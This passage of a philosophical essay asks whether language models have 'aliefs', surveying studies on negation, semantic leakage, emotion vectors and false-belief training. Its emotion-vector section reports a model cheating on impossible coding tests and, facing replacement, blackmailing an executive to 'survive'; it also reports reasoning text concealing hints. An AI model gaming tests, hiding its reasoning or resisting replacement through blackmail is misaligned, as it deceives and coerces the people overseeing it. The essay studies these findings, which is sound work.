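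A model's reasoning text sometimes argues for an answer that the model got from somewhere else. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, then looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning text 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 mentioned it 39% of the time. In the remaining cases, a reader would have thought the model had worked out the answer for itself.

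A tester could find out when a model's answer becomes fixed by cutting off the reasoning after each sentence and asking for the answer right away. If the answer is the same from the first sentence on, and changing the later steps doesn't affect it, those steps only justify the answer, which is then as automatic as one given without any reasoning.

This suggests that a better way out of the dilemma is to check whether an answer survives scrutiny. Nagel considers a view on which a state counts as a belief if the person would assent to it when asked, even if they never deliberated about it. By the same standard, if a model reasons in a way that affects the outcome, its immediate answer is belief-like if the model would keep it and a candidate for alief if the model would reject it.

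Both kinds of answer can then come from the same computation. The standard also doesn't require a sharp line between rational and automatic responses, which Schwitzgebel denies exists. Its weakness is that a bad answer could count as belief-like only because the model reasons too poorly to reject it.

### Believable conclusions

Two influences can also compete within a single answer. People judge arguments partly by whether the conclusion sounds true. For example, "All dogs are animals, all poodles are animals, so all poodles are dogs" can seem fine until someone replaces the poodles with cats. Psychologists call this a *content effect*. Another occurs in the Wason selection task, where people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. The task is easier for people when the rule is about underage drinking than about letters and numbers.

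Millière and Buckner report that Lampinen and colleagues (2024) found the same effects in language models. The models were more accurate when the believable answer was also the logical one. They were less confident about problems that took people longer to solve.

Millière and Buckner also describe work by Kim and colleagues (2025), who examined what happens inside models as they solve syllogisms, which are short arguments like the one about poodles. Kim and colleagues found a *circuit* (a part of the network that does a particular job) that handled syllogisms the same way whatever they were about. But world knowledge in other parts of the network could override this circuit, particularly when the logic led to an unbelievable conclusion.

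This weakens the objection that a model has only one route to an answer. A model produces every token with the same kind of pass, but within a pass a general procedure and a learned association can favor different answers. This conflict only partly resembles the one on the Skywalk, because in the syllogisms the influence that overrides the logic is information about the world. The model would probably endorse that information, so it is more like a belief than an alief.

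How often an association guides behavior also depends on what opposes it. Nagel cites a study in which people with and without a spider phobia had similar scores on tests of automatic associations. The researchers concluded that most people have negative associations with spiders but can override them. Nagel also cites a larger review, which found that automatic attitudes predict behavior mainly when people have little opportunity or motivation to control themselves.

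Something similar might explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better than Claude Opus 4.6 on altered riddles, although both remembered the same number of the originals. Perhaps the familiar wording brings up the familiar answer in both models, and Gemini is better at overriding it. If so, measuring a model's error rate will miss the alief-like tendencies that the model overrides.

### What the priming studies were worth

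Gendler thought aliefs steer much of ordinary behavior. The 2007 draft of *Alief and Belief* supports this with studies of *priming*, in which a word or image affects what people do next without their realizing it. Many of these studies came from the psychologist John Bargh and his team. In one, people made sentences out of scrambled words, then found the experimenter deep in conversation when they came for their next task. Most of those who had seen words like "disturb" and "brazen" interrupted within ten minutes, while almost none of those who had seen words like "respect" and "courteous" did.

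Participants in every group rated the experimenter as about equally polite. Gendler took this as evidence that the words had affected their behavior directly, without changing their conscious judgment of the situation. In her view, the words had activated an alief.

Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows reported an even more famous result in 1996. They had 30 students unscramble sentences and secretly timed them as they walked down a corridor. Students who had seen words associated with old age, such as "wrinkle" and "bingo", took 8.28 seconds on average, compared with 7.30 for the others. Gendler suggested that the students who had seen these words alieved something like "Old. Tired. Be careful walking to that elevator."

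Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the experiment in their 2012 paper, *Behavioral Priming: It's All in the Mind, but Whose Mind?* They timed 120 people with infrared sensors and found no reliable difference in walking speed. In a second experiment, the words slowed people down only when the experimenters expected them to. This suggests the experimenters had somehow influenced the participants.

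In the draft, Gendler wrote that hundreds of studies had established the basic phenomenon "beyond any reasonable doubt". That now looks much too confident. Her main argument still holds, because the Skywalk and fudge examples don't depend on this kind of priming. But her broader claim, that aliefs guide people from moment to moment without their noticing, has lost some of its best-known support.

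The fact that words in a prompt affect a model as primes affect people therefore does not show that the model has aliefs. The influence of earlier words on later ones is far more certain in models than in people, because predicting text depends on it. Hagendorff and Fabi suggest that this influence helps explain models' answers to trick questions. A term in the question makes related words more probable, and training text contains few examples of challenging a question because people rarely reply that way. This is association without any obvious feeling, whereas Gendler's standard cases of alief have both.

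### Emotion representations

Language models often write as if they had feelings. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, investigated what lies behind this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write about 205,000 short stories, each about a character experiencing one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the network's activations over the relevant stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions:

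$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171} \bar{h}_k$$

Here $\bar{h}_e$ is the average activation for emotion $e$, and $v_e$ is that emotion's *vector*, a direction in the space of possible activations. The researchers also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text. They could then measure how strongly the model's activations pointed toward "afraid" or "calm" while it read or wrote other text.

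The vectors responded to the meaning of a situation as well as to emotional words. In one prompt, a cheerful user said that a dose of Tylenol had taken away all their pain and asked for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000, the "terrified" vector became more active.

A pattern can accompany a behavior without influencing it, so the researchers also *steered* the model by adding a vector to its activations. A strength of 0.05 means the added vector was 5% as long as a typical activation. They first tested how steering changed the model's preferences between pairs of activities, and ranked the activities with Elo scores, the system used for chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, this would turn an even choice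 into one the model makes about 77% of the time.

Steering also affected whether the model cheated. The researchers gave it seven programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass. As they moved from suppressing the "desperate" vector (−0.1) to strengthening it (+0.1), cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. The same change to the "calm" vector reduced cheating from about 65% to about 10%.

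In one of these tasks, the model had to add up a list of numbers impossibly fast. It could pass the tests by checking the first few numbers, assuming that the rest were evenly spaced, and using a formula. Without steering, it did this 30% of the time. When steered toward "desperate" at a strength of +0.05, it did so every time, although an example of its reasoning text showed no clear sign of desperation. So a model's reasoning text can look composed while an emotion-like state affects what it does. Suppressing "calm" left more visible traces in the text, such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT."

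In another experiment, an earlier version of the model played an office assistant that was about to be replaced. It learned from company emails that the executive in charge was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22% of runs without steering, in 72% when steered with "desperate" at +0.05, and in none when steered with "calm" at the same strength. Steering with "happy" and with "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the effect of steering doesn't depend only on whether an emotion is pleasant. Strong "angry" steering led the model to expose the affair to the whole company, so it could no longer blackmail him by threatening to reveal it.

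Sofroniew and colleagues call these states *functional emotions*, and stress that having them doesn't imply the model feels anything. The states also differ from human emotions in how long they last. Someone who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, but the vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text. The researchers looked for a lasting emotional state and didn't find one, though they may have missed it. Luo Lab, in *how emotions affect llms*, considers it debatable whether emotional computations in a model can teach us about those in brains.

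The same vectors are active for the assistant, the user and characters in stories, so the model may represent emotions without having them, as a novelist can describe a terrified character while feeling calm. Sofroniew and colleagues answer that a chatbot works by playing the character of an assistant, so whatever represents that character's emotions affects what the chatbot does. The steering results support this. A novelist's calm normally shows in how the novelist acts, but the model has no actions outside the roles it plays.

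A bigger gap for alief is that these experiments didn't test whether the model acted against what it endorses. The researchers didn't ask the model whether cheating on the tests was acceptable and compare its answer with what it did. They also didn't test altered riddles, so we don't know whether anything like an emotion is involved when a model says that the surgeon is the boy's mother.

### What it takes to ready an action

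A language model has no muscles to tense. Its nearest equivalent to a readied motor routine is a change in the probabilities of what it will write next. Every pass gives some probability to every token, so the mere fact that a response is possible can't count as readiness. A cue has to make a particular action more likely than it would otherwise have been:

$$\text{readiness} = P(\text{action} \mid \text{context with cue}) - P(\text{action} \mid \text{context without cue})$$

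Suppose, as an invented example, that an assistant is tidying a folder, and the word "urgent" in a file name raises the chance that it deletes the file from 1% to 12%. The word has made the assistant readier to delete the file, even though it keeps the file in 88% of runs. In those runs, the assistant is like the visitor who walks across the Skywalk with a dry mouth. But nearly any word in a prompt shifts some probabilities, so this test of readiness is very easy to pass. A motor routine is also more organized than a slightly higher chance of one word.

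Better evidence would show that the model prepares a whole response before starting it. Sofroniew and colleagues found something like this for emotional tone. They compared emotion vectors at the last token before the assistant's reply with those during the reply. Across eight prompts, the correlation was 0.87, while measurements at the end of the user's message had a correlation of 0.59 with those during the reply. The model had apparently prepared the tone of its own reply as well as registering the user's mood. Millière and Buckner mention other studies in which models anticipate later tokens or plan moves in text-based games.

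What the model is connected to also matters. On the Skywalk, the visitor says one thing and her body does another. In an ordinary chat, the endorsement and the conflicting response are both text, so it is harder to call one a belief and the other an action. The contrast is clearer when a model can call *tools*, which means it writes a command that other software carries out, for example by sending an email or deleting a file. If a model explains why a file must be kept and then deletes it, apologizing doesn't undo the deletion.

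### Action without desire

Nagel has a more basic doubt about the link between alief and action. On the traditional view, a belief represents how things are and moves someone to act only in combination with a desire. Someone who believes it is raining will take an umbrella if they want to stay dry. An alief is supposed to both represent a situation and motivate action by itself. But Gendler's cases might instead involve unusually strong and inflexible desires, such as the desires to stay alive and to avoid contamination. The mere appearance of danger might trigger them. Because these desires hardly ever change, their contribution would be easy to overlook.

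A natural test is to change the desire and see whether the response changes. This is difficult with people, who can't give up a desire such as wanting to live just for an experiment. With a model, we can at least change the goal in the instructions. A tester could present the altered surgeon riddle as an exam question, as a reading exercise for a child and as a request for a joke. If the model gives the stock answer whatever the goal is, the cue is probably producing it directly. If it gives that answer only when the goal is to sound clever, the goal is helping to produce it.

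Models may not have desires in the full sense. Millière and Buckner describe a proposal by the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2025), who counts a system as an agent if it can learn to choose outputs because they help achieve a goal. Many systems built around language models arguably qualify as agents. But Butlin thinks having desires also involves using goals in practical reasoning and learning a coherent set of goals, whereas most of these systems get theirs from their designers.

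By this standard, the cheating and blackmail look more like the pursuit of a goal than like alief. The model was trying to pass the tests or to avoid replacement, and it reasoned about how. In one steered run, it wrote that threatening the executive was its "only chance to survive". An emotion-like state influenced the methods it chose, as fear might influence someone who acts on a belief and a desire. In a case of alief, such as backing away from a glass floor that one knows is safe, the response serves no such plan.

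### The conscious subject

Gendler requires that the subject of an alief be conscious, though the alief itself can become active unconsciously. This requirement remains an obstacle to attributing aliefs to language models.

Millière and Buckner see an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. Some of these experts think consciousness depends on biology. Others think machines could be conscious, but that language models lack features that leading theories require, such as feedback loops that maintain an internal state. The public is less skeptical, with 67% of American adults in one survey attributing at least some consciousness to ChatGPT. If the experts are right, current models have no aliefs in Gendler's original sense.

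But consciousness does little to separate alief from belief, since a conscious subject has both. Someone interested in how models behave can therefore drop the requirement of consciousness, as Chalmers does for belief. They then also have to define the feeling by its function, because Gendler's definition of an occurrent alief requires the subject to experience the feeling.

Gendler allows for aliefs without an obvious feeling or a clear motor routine, which makes it easier to count responses to altered riddles as aliefs. But if an alief needs no conscious subject, no feeling and no action beyond the next few words, it is only a response that a cue brings up by association, and that describes nearly everything a model writes.

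The most promising cases each have different parts of the definition:

| Case | Set off by a cue | State like a feeling | Readied action | Conflict with endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock answers to altered riddles | Yes | Not shown | Only a reply | Likely |
| GPT-3's answers to trick questions | Yes | Not shown | Only a reply | Likely |
| Cheating on impossible coding tasks | Yes, by failed tests | Yes, in function | Yes, but in pursuit of a goal | Not tested |

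Much of the definition therefore applies to models, but its parts appear separately. Gendler's reply to Egan, that an alief is more than a thought plus a feeling plus an impulse, depends on the three occurring together. Researchers could test whether they do in models by measuring emotion vectors while a model answers altered riddles, then steering those vectors. If steering changed how often the model gave the stock answer, but not what it affirmed about the surgeon, the feeling-like state would be part of the response. If steering made no difference, the stock answer could at best be one of the aliefs without feeling that Gendler allows.

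## Do the responses ignore negation and rewording, as aliefs do?

Gendler uses two experiments with bottles of sugar to support her claim that alief involves no acceptance. In the second, the cue was a word with "not" in front of it.

### The cyanide labels

In the first experiment, from 1986, Paul Rozin's participants watched sugar being poured into two bottles, then chose which bottle to label "sugar" and which to label "sodium cyanide". Afterwards they were reluctant to eat sugar from the bottle with the cyanide label. According to Rozin's team, participants knew their reluctance was foolish but felt it anyway. A later paper by the same group, *Head versus heart*, notes that people were surprisingly willing to admit to such feelings, most clearly in the cyanide studies.

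In *The Sympathetic Magical Law of Similarity, Nominal Realism and Neglect of Negatives*, Rozin, Markwith and Ross (1990) replaced the poison label with one denying that the contents were poison. The experimenter poured cane sugar into two brown bottles and told participants what it was. One label read "sucrose, table sugar". The other read "not sodium cyanide, not poison" and had a red skull and crossbones with the word "not" in front of it. Participants again chose which label went on which bottle, and the experimenter added half a spoonful from each bottle to a separate cup of red Kool-Aid.

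People were still quite reluctant to drink from the cup with sugar labeled "not poison". The researchers concluded that this kind of magical thinking "seems to ignore negatives". Their conclusion may be slightly too strong, because the effect was weaker than in the 1986 study.

### Alief without acceptance

The 1986 result doesn't separate alief from imagination, because people who read "sodium cyanide" may imagine that the bottle contains cyanide, which would be a form of acceptance. Gendler thinks the "not poison" label rules this out. Someone who reads it would imagine, if anything, that the bottle contains no cyanide, which they also believe. They hesitate even though they don't accept in any way that there is cyanide, so the word itself must have triggered the alief.

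A defender of imagination could reply that people first imagine the poison and then cancel the thought. Gendler finds it implausible that a canceled thought would make anyone hesitate. But *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that people understand negation by first retrieving what it denies. Even so, if the thought keeps affecting people after they cancel it, it does so without their acceptance, which is Gendler's point. Mandelbaum uses the same bottles to argue that the state behind the hesitation has propositional content.

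Gendler also concludes that aliefs depend on wording. Philosophers call a context *opaque* if swapping two names for the same thing can turn a true statement into a false one. For example, someone who doesn't know that the morning star and the evening star are both Venus can believe something about one and not the other. Learning that they are the same normally removes the difference. Gendler calls alief *hyperopaque* because the difference can remain even then. A person can keep in mind that "not poison" and "safe to consume" pick out the same substances and still have very different aliefs in response to the two phrases. Imagination is different, since someone who keeps the equivalence in mind and imagines one thereby imagines the other.

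Hyperopacity follows from Gendler's view that associations become active regardless of a person's attitude to the idea. The 1990 experiment doesn't demonstrate hyperopacity directly, because its comparison label was "sucrose, table sugar", which gives more information than "not poison".

### A bottle test for models

We could give a similar choice to a cooking assistant that can use or refuse an ingredient. Three labels would show how much of the word's influence survives the "not":

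$$r = \frac{P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{not poison}) - P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{sugar})}{P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{poison}) - P(\text{refuse} \mid \text{sugar})}$$

*r* is 0 if the "not" fully cancels the word's influence and 1 if it has no effect. As an invented example, suppose the assistant refuses the ingredient in 90% of runs when the label is "poison", 10% when it is "sugar" and 30% when it is "not poison". Then *r* is (30 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 0.25, so a quarter of the word's influence remains.

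But the model might fail to process the "not" in some runs. If it took "not poison" to mean "poison" in a quarter of runs and "sugar" in the rest, it would refuse in 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10% = 30% of runs, the same figure. Asking the model directly about the label, in separate copies of the context, could distinguish the two explanations. If it gets the label wrong in 25% of the copies, misreading can explain the whole effect. If it gets the label wrong in only 1%, misreading at that rate would raise refusals from 10% to 10.8%, and something else must explain the rest. As with the surgeon riddle, a careful tester would also have the model write down what the label means before it chooses.

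The context should also state that the ingredient is sugar and that the label is part of a harmless exercise. Otherwise, refusing might be sensible, since many people would wonder why an unfamiliar jar was marked "not poison".

To test for hyperopacity, the tester would ask the model whether "not poison" and "safe to consume" are equivalent in this situation. If the model agrees, the tester would try each label in a fresh copy of the context. An alief triggered by the word "poison" should produce more refusals with "not poison" than with "safe to consume", even though both labels are reassuring.

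### Negated questions

Researchers have known for years that language models have trouble with negation. In 2020, Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze tested early models with negated prompts and argued that pretraining does not teach negation well enough. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work found some of these models did respond to negation, given enough context.

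The problem persists in much newer models. Yoon and colleagues created 105,048 examples by inserting "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six benchmarks. For instance, "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?", to which any city except Madrid would be a reasonable answer. They gave eight models the two versions separately and looked at cases where the model had answered the original question correctly.

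The models repeated the original answer to the negated question in 37% to 71% of these cases. GPT-5.6 Luna did so 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%. In the six open models, repetition was more common when the model had been more confident in the original answer. We would expect this if a strong association can override the "not", but also if the models took the "not" for a typing error, since the negated question looks stranger when the answer to the ordinary one is more obvious. The researchers checked that their questions were grammatical and unambiguous, but didn't ask the models to explain what the questions meant.

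They also looked at what happens inside four of the open models when negation works. The "not" weakens the parts of the network that retrieve "Madrid" and strengthens a default alternative, such as "Paris". The original answer returns if the suppression is too weak or if that answer is itself the default. On this account, negation in the models suppresses the original answer, whereas people seem to use that answer to work out what to exclude.

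Zhou and colleagues provide the best evidence that models process the "not" even when they get the answer wrong. They gave six open models 648 pairs of prompts, such as one about an animal that can fly and one about an animal that cannot, and compared the probabilities of two possible next words. The models gave the right word the higher probability for 92% to 97% of the positive prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones, which is close to chance. Yet in 95% to 98% of pairs, the negation shifted the odds toward the right word.

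Both results can be true because a shift can be in the right direction but too small to change which word is more likely. Suppose "bird" is 50 times as likely as "dog" after "An animal that can fly is a", but only twice as likely when "can" is changed to "cannot". The model has responded strongly to the negation, but "bird" is still the more likely word.

The researchers traced many of the errors to *attention heads*, components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Some heads in the later layers promoted words that usually go with the negated word, regardless of the "not". When the researchers disabled attention from a chosen layer onward, accuracy on the negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. So in at least some cases, other parts of the network had processed the negation correctly and the later heads had overridden them.

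This resembles the conflict in Gendler's examples, in which an association competes with something the person understands. But Zhou and colleagues measured the model's preference between two words, not its answer to a question about the prompt. Part of the network can process a negation even if the model can't report it. We would need to ask the model whether the animal in the prompt can fly, then see whether it still completes the sentence with "bird".

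*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when prompts used simple negation and 100% of the time when they used compound negation. These failures are poor candidates for alief because the model's endorsement is wrong too.

### Being told not to mention something

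People who try not to think of a white bear often find themselves thinking of it more, an effect that psychologists call *ironic rebound*. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, looked for it in nine open models. Their 5,000 prompts introduced a topic, such as a trip to Paris, and told the model not to mention a particular word, such as "Eiffel". Up to 1,024 tokens of other text followed. The researchers then measured how probable the forbidden word was as the next token, compared with its average probability after the longest stretches of text:

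$$\Delta s = \log_2 P(\text{forbidden word}) - \text{average } \log_2 P(\text{forbidden word after the longest texts})$$

An increase of 1 means that the word has become twice as probable. In most of the models, the forbidden word was more probable soon after the instruction, and this rebound faded as more text followed. GPT-OSS-20B was an exception, with little rebound or even a drop in the word's probability. In the models that showed the rebound, 15 to 20 attention heads typically accounted for at least 80% of it, while heads in the earlier layers tended to suppress the word.

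This doesn't show that the "do not" backfired, because a word that has just appeared in the context often becomes more probable anyway, and that effect fades as other text follows. The study's neutral condition left out the whole instruction, including the forbidden word. A fairer test would compare "do not mention the Eiffel" with a sentence that simply mentions it.

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) made roughly this comparison by measuring how easily a concept could be recovered from a model's internal activations. The concept was easiest to recover when the prompt mentioned it, somewhat harder when the prompt told the model to suppress it, and much harder when it was absent. The instruction reduced the concept's presence without removing it, and there was no consistent rebound in the strong sense. The order was similar in Rozin's experiments, where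 "cyanide" had the largest effect, "not cyanide" a smaller one and "sugar" presumably none.

The similarity is limited because a model has to represent a forbidden word to avoid it. Someone keeping quiet about a surprise party also has the party in mind. The suppressed concept would have to influence the model's behavior, in a way that conflicts with the instruction the model has understood, to count as part of an alief.

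### Training on claims marked as false

The studies so far concern negation in a prompt, but a model can also encounter denials during training. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents, typically 40,000 for each false claim, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages. In one variation, every invented document began with a warning that it was synthetic and designed to make models believe something false. In another, the warning also identified which parts were false. A third version labelled the text "a fake document from Makebelievistan".

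For blatantly false claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, the warnings weakened the effect of training. But they made little or no difference for more plausible falsehoods, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The model still tended to treat these as true after training. When asked directly whether such documents were trustworthy, however, models easily spotted the warnings and recognized that the documents were false.

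This comes closer than the other studies to showing a model that understands a denial and is swayed anyway. Slocum and colleagues leave open whether the model fails to use its understanding during training or understands the warning and absorbs the claim regardless. A warning might not help much simply because training rewards the model for predicting the words of the document, and those words assert the claim whether or not a warning comes first.

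The wording of the instructions mattered in one case. When the researchers trained the model on chats that told it to *pretend* the false claims were true, it no longer treated them as true in ordinary conversation. They suggest that this training changed how the model role-plays but not how it normally answers.

But a model trained on documents with warnings affirms the false claim when asked about it, whereas Rozin's participants never came to believe that their sugar was cyanide. The result is therefore not belief-discordant and looks more like a false belief than an alief. The model also recognizes that a document is false in one context and later accepts the claim in another.

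None of these studies shows that a model can report the "not" and still respond as if it were absent, as people did in the bottle experiment. Yoon and colleagues found that models often answer as if the "not" were absent, but didn't check whether the models could report it. Zhou and colleagues found that models process negation internally, but didn't ask the models about it. For now, a partial failure to process "not" explains the errors at least as well as alief does.

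### Different wordings of the same question

Rewording a prompt can substantially change a model's answer. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent descriptions of a vote in which individual and group interests conflict. Each model responded to each description 20 times. The models chose Option B in 4.3% of responses to one description and 68.8% of responses to the other.

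That difference is large, but it doesn't test hyperopacity, because the researchers, rather than the model, judged the descriptions to be equivalent. A model that fails to notice the equivalence is like someone who doesn't know that the morning star is the evening star, so ordinary opacity can explain its answers. The same applies to an older result. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) found that models with about 100 million weights gave consistent answers to paraphrased questions less than 70% of the time. The dataset determined which questions counted as paraphrases, and those models were very small by today's standards.

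Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, came closer to the right test by having GPT-3.5 itself paraphrase each question or translate it into another language, then answer both versions. Consistency was the fraction of pairs that received equivalent answers, whether or not the answers were correct. For example, naming Marrakesh as the capital of Morocco in both English and German would count as consistent, although the capital is Rabat.

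GPT-3.5 often gave inconsistent answers, even to questions about simple facts. It had written the alternative versions of the questions itself, aiming to preserve their meaning, so in principle it should have treated them as equivalent. But translating a question is not quite the same as judging that two questions mean the same thing, and a model can make mistakes in either. *Separating form and meaning* (2023), an earlier study of ChatGPT, reported ruling out changes of meaning by the model's own standards.

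That study found that consistency was notably lower when the model's answer was wrong, which suggests that many of the inconsistencies came from guessing. A model that doesn't know the answer may guess one thing in English and another in German, even if neither wording triggers a particular association. Hyperopacity predicts a specific kind of inconsistency, in which the answer shifts toward whatever the particular words bring to mind.

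*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) proposes that small changes in wording may activate different associations and so lead a model to retrieve different information, even when it has the relevant knowledge. But inconsistent answers could also come from uncertainty or from errors in interpreting the question.

Models aren't always sensitive to rewording. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) examined choices about whether to protect a living subject or an object first. One model reworded 285 questions, and two others checked that the meaning had stayed the same. Across the 262 pairs that remained, the four models tested showed no statistically reliable change in how often they put the living subject first. This result is better evidence about rewording in general than about alief, because the rewrites had to keep the same subject, object and physical situation, so they probably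 kept most of the cues that might trigger an alief.

A good test would change the cue and keep the meaning. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* is a useful starting point. It found that accuracy differed greatly depending on whether the same negation was expressed with a prefix or the word "not", a difference like that between "impossible" and "not possible". A tester could ask each model whether the two forms mean the same, include its answer in the context, and then give it the task in one form or the other. If accuracy still differed, failure to recognize the equivalence would no longer explain it. The tester would still have to show that the wording triggered a competing association and didn't just make the sentence harder to process.

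## Are the responses mere associations, or do they have propositional content?

Rozin's participants hesitated over the sugar labeled "sodium cyanide" and over nothing else in the room. In *Against Alief*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum argues that this is a serious problem for alief. He thinks only a state with the structure of a claim could direct the hesitation at one particular bottle, and that such a state looks a lot like an ordinary belief.

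The same question arises for language models, where researchers can also alter the internal links between an object and its properties and see how the answers change.

### Mandelbaum's dilemma

Gendler's definition leaves open whether the representation in an alief is a full claim, such as "that bottle contains cyanide", or just a cluster of ideas, such as "cyanide" and "danger". Mandelbaum argues that neither option gives us a good reason to believe in aliefs.

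The difference matters because only a claim can serve as a premise. The claim about the bottle, together with "cyanide is deadly", implies that drinking from the bottle could kill you. Nothing follows from the ideas alone, even if one brings the other to mind.

Suppose that aliefs have propositional content. Mandelbaum finds each feature from Gendler's definition in familiar mental states. Someone who believes there is a tiger in their bed will feel afraid and get ready to run, so this belief comes with a feeling and a motor routine. Beliefs can also be unconscious, and they can lie dormant until an internal or external cue activates them. People may realize they are hungry because their stomach rumbles, or because a friend points out that they are eating potato chips they don't even like.

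Even the concept of a penguin seems to have the three components. Thinking about penguins makes people quicker to say "penguin" and to spot a penguin, and it may give them a slight warm feeling. Mandelbaum cites research suggesting that all concepts carry faint feelings like this, called *microvalences*, which help with quick choices such as which coffee mug to take. He admits that there was still little evidence for this.

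On this view, "alief" is a new label for states we already knew about. Gendler could reply that Mandelbaum has left out the most important feature. Someone who believes there is a tiger in the bed accepts that it is there, whereas Rozin's participants denied that the bottle contained poison. But Mandelbaum thinks people can have contradictory beliefs, and he suspects that an unconscious belief about the cyanide explains the hesitation. Whether that is possible depends on whether belief requires acceptance, which the definition of alief can't settle.

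If aliefs contain only associations, they are clearly distinct from beliefs, but Mandelbaum argues that they then cannot explain the behavior Gendler introduced them to explain. He supports this with an argument about binding and another about inference.

### Why the bottle and not the window?

*Binding* means attaching a property to one particular object and not to others nearby. Gendler gives the content of the alief in the cyanide study as "cyanide, dangerous, avoid". Mandelbaum asks what the person is supposed to avoid. If the three ideas just occur one after another, without binding, it is unclear why the person would avoid the bottle and not, say, the window.

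Mandelbaum contrasts this with a study in which holding a warm cup of coffee made people friendlier in general, not just toward the cup, as he would expect from a pure association. Some similar priming studies have failed to replicate, so the result may not be reliable, but it illustrates the difference well.

Adding the bottle to the list of ideas wouldn't help, because "that, dangerous, cyanide, avoid" is still a list. Mandelbaum thinks the person needs a thought more like "that is dangerous cyanide, avoid it".

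A defender of alief could reply that perception links the response to its object. Someone who touches a hot pan pulls their hand away from the pan and not from the window, and we don't need a proposition to explain this. The label could likewise both trigger the aversion and give it a target. But as Mandelbaum describes the study, the experimenter emptied the bottles into separate glasses and added water, and participants were then more hesitant to drink from one of the glasses. That glass had no label, so they must have kept track of where its sugar came from, which a simple reflex doesn't do.

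### The washed bandana

Mandelbaum's argument about inference starts from the fact that people will pay extra for clothes worn by a celebrity they admire. He cites a study in which people were willing to pay far less after learning that the clothes had been washed. His example is a bandana that once belonged to George Clooney.

The drop in the bandana's price after washing makes more sense if fans treat "this bandana contains some of Clooney's essence" as a premise than if they merely associate the bandana with him. They can combine the premise with their knowledge that washing removes things from cloth, and conclude that the essence has gone. If they had only the association, washing shouldn't matter much, because the bandana is still the one he wore and people don't generally dislike clean clothes.

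Mandelbaum expects similar reasoning in the cyanide study. Participants would probably predict that other people wouldn't want to drink from the bottle labeled "cyanide" either. Perhaps they reason unconsciously that the bottle contains poison, that people don't like drinking poison, and that people therefore won't like drinking from this bottle.

A reviewer of Mandelbaum's paper suggested that ordinary beliefs could do this reasoning while the alief only causes the hesitation. Mandelbaum agrees that ordinary beliefs can explain some inferences, such as the inference that the sugar will stay in the bottle when someone moves it. But the participants believe neither bottle contains poison, and they can assume that other participants know this too. If they also think other people are mostly rational, they should predict that others will have no preference between the bottles.

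This answer is not very convincing, because people know that others can be squeamish. A participant can predict that others will avoid a bottle labeled cyanide without believing, even unconsciously, that it contains poison. Mandelbaum himself notes that people can often predict the less than rational behavior of others in experiments.

The bandana is better evidence, since few fans would say that clothes contain a celebrity's essence. Some of them may just want a bandana with Clooney's actual sweat on it. But if Mandelbaum is right about the rest, the state behind their behavior acts as a premise, which an association can't do.

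### Semantic leakage

The closest thing in language models to the warm cup is *semantic leakage*, in which a word in the prompt influences an answer it should have nothing to do with. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) named the effect in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* In their examples, GPT-4o completed "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver", and gave "eucalyptus leaves" as the favorite food of a man who likes koalas.

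The researchers wrote 109 prompts of this kind and paired each with a control prompt that left out the irrelevant concept, such as "His favorite food is". A pair scored 1 if the answer to the full prompt was closer in meaning to the concept, 0 if the answer to the control was closer, and 0.5 for a tie. The *leak rate* is the average score as a percentage, and a model with no leakage would score 50%.

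Thirteen models had leakage rates between 61% and 86%, depending on the model and how similarity was measured. Human judges who didn't know the purpose of the study also found leakage, at a rate of about 67% for the largest Llama 3 model. The Llama models leaked most when they always picked the most probable token, so random sampling doesn't explain the effect.

Some of the examples involve idioms. In one prompt, a woman gives a man "the green light" for a project, and he later sends out invitations in a colored envelope. GPT-3.5 made the envelope bright green. The word "green" was enough to produce this answer. Nothing in the prompt is literally green, so the model can't have inferred the color from a claim about a green object.

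In the koala example, the model might instead be characterizing one eccentric man. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested this with prompts about two people, such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models still leaked well above chance, and four leaked more than they did when the prompt was about one person. The models therefore didn't have to attribute Henry's liking for koalas to Michael for it to affect their answers about Michael's favorite food.

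Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern with gender stereotypes. They tested 124 stereotypically gendered concepts, such as a cosmetics store and a hardware store. The models had to give the likely gender of a person who either shopped at the store or only walked past it. When a concept associated with women was merely part of the scene, the models answered "female" 34.8% of the time, compared with 14.2% without it. Across all the concepts, mere presence shifted answers toward the stereotype 73% as much as direct engagement did.

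We can use these figures to estimate how much of the effect depends on binding:

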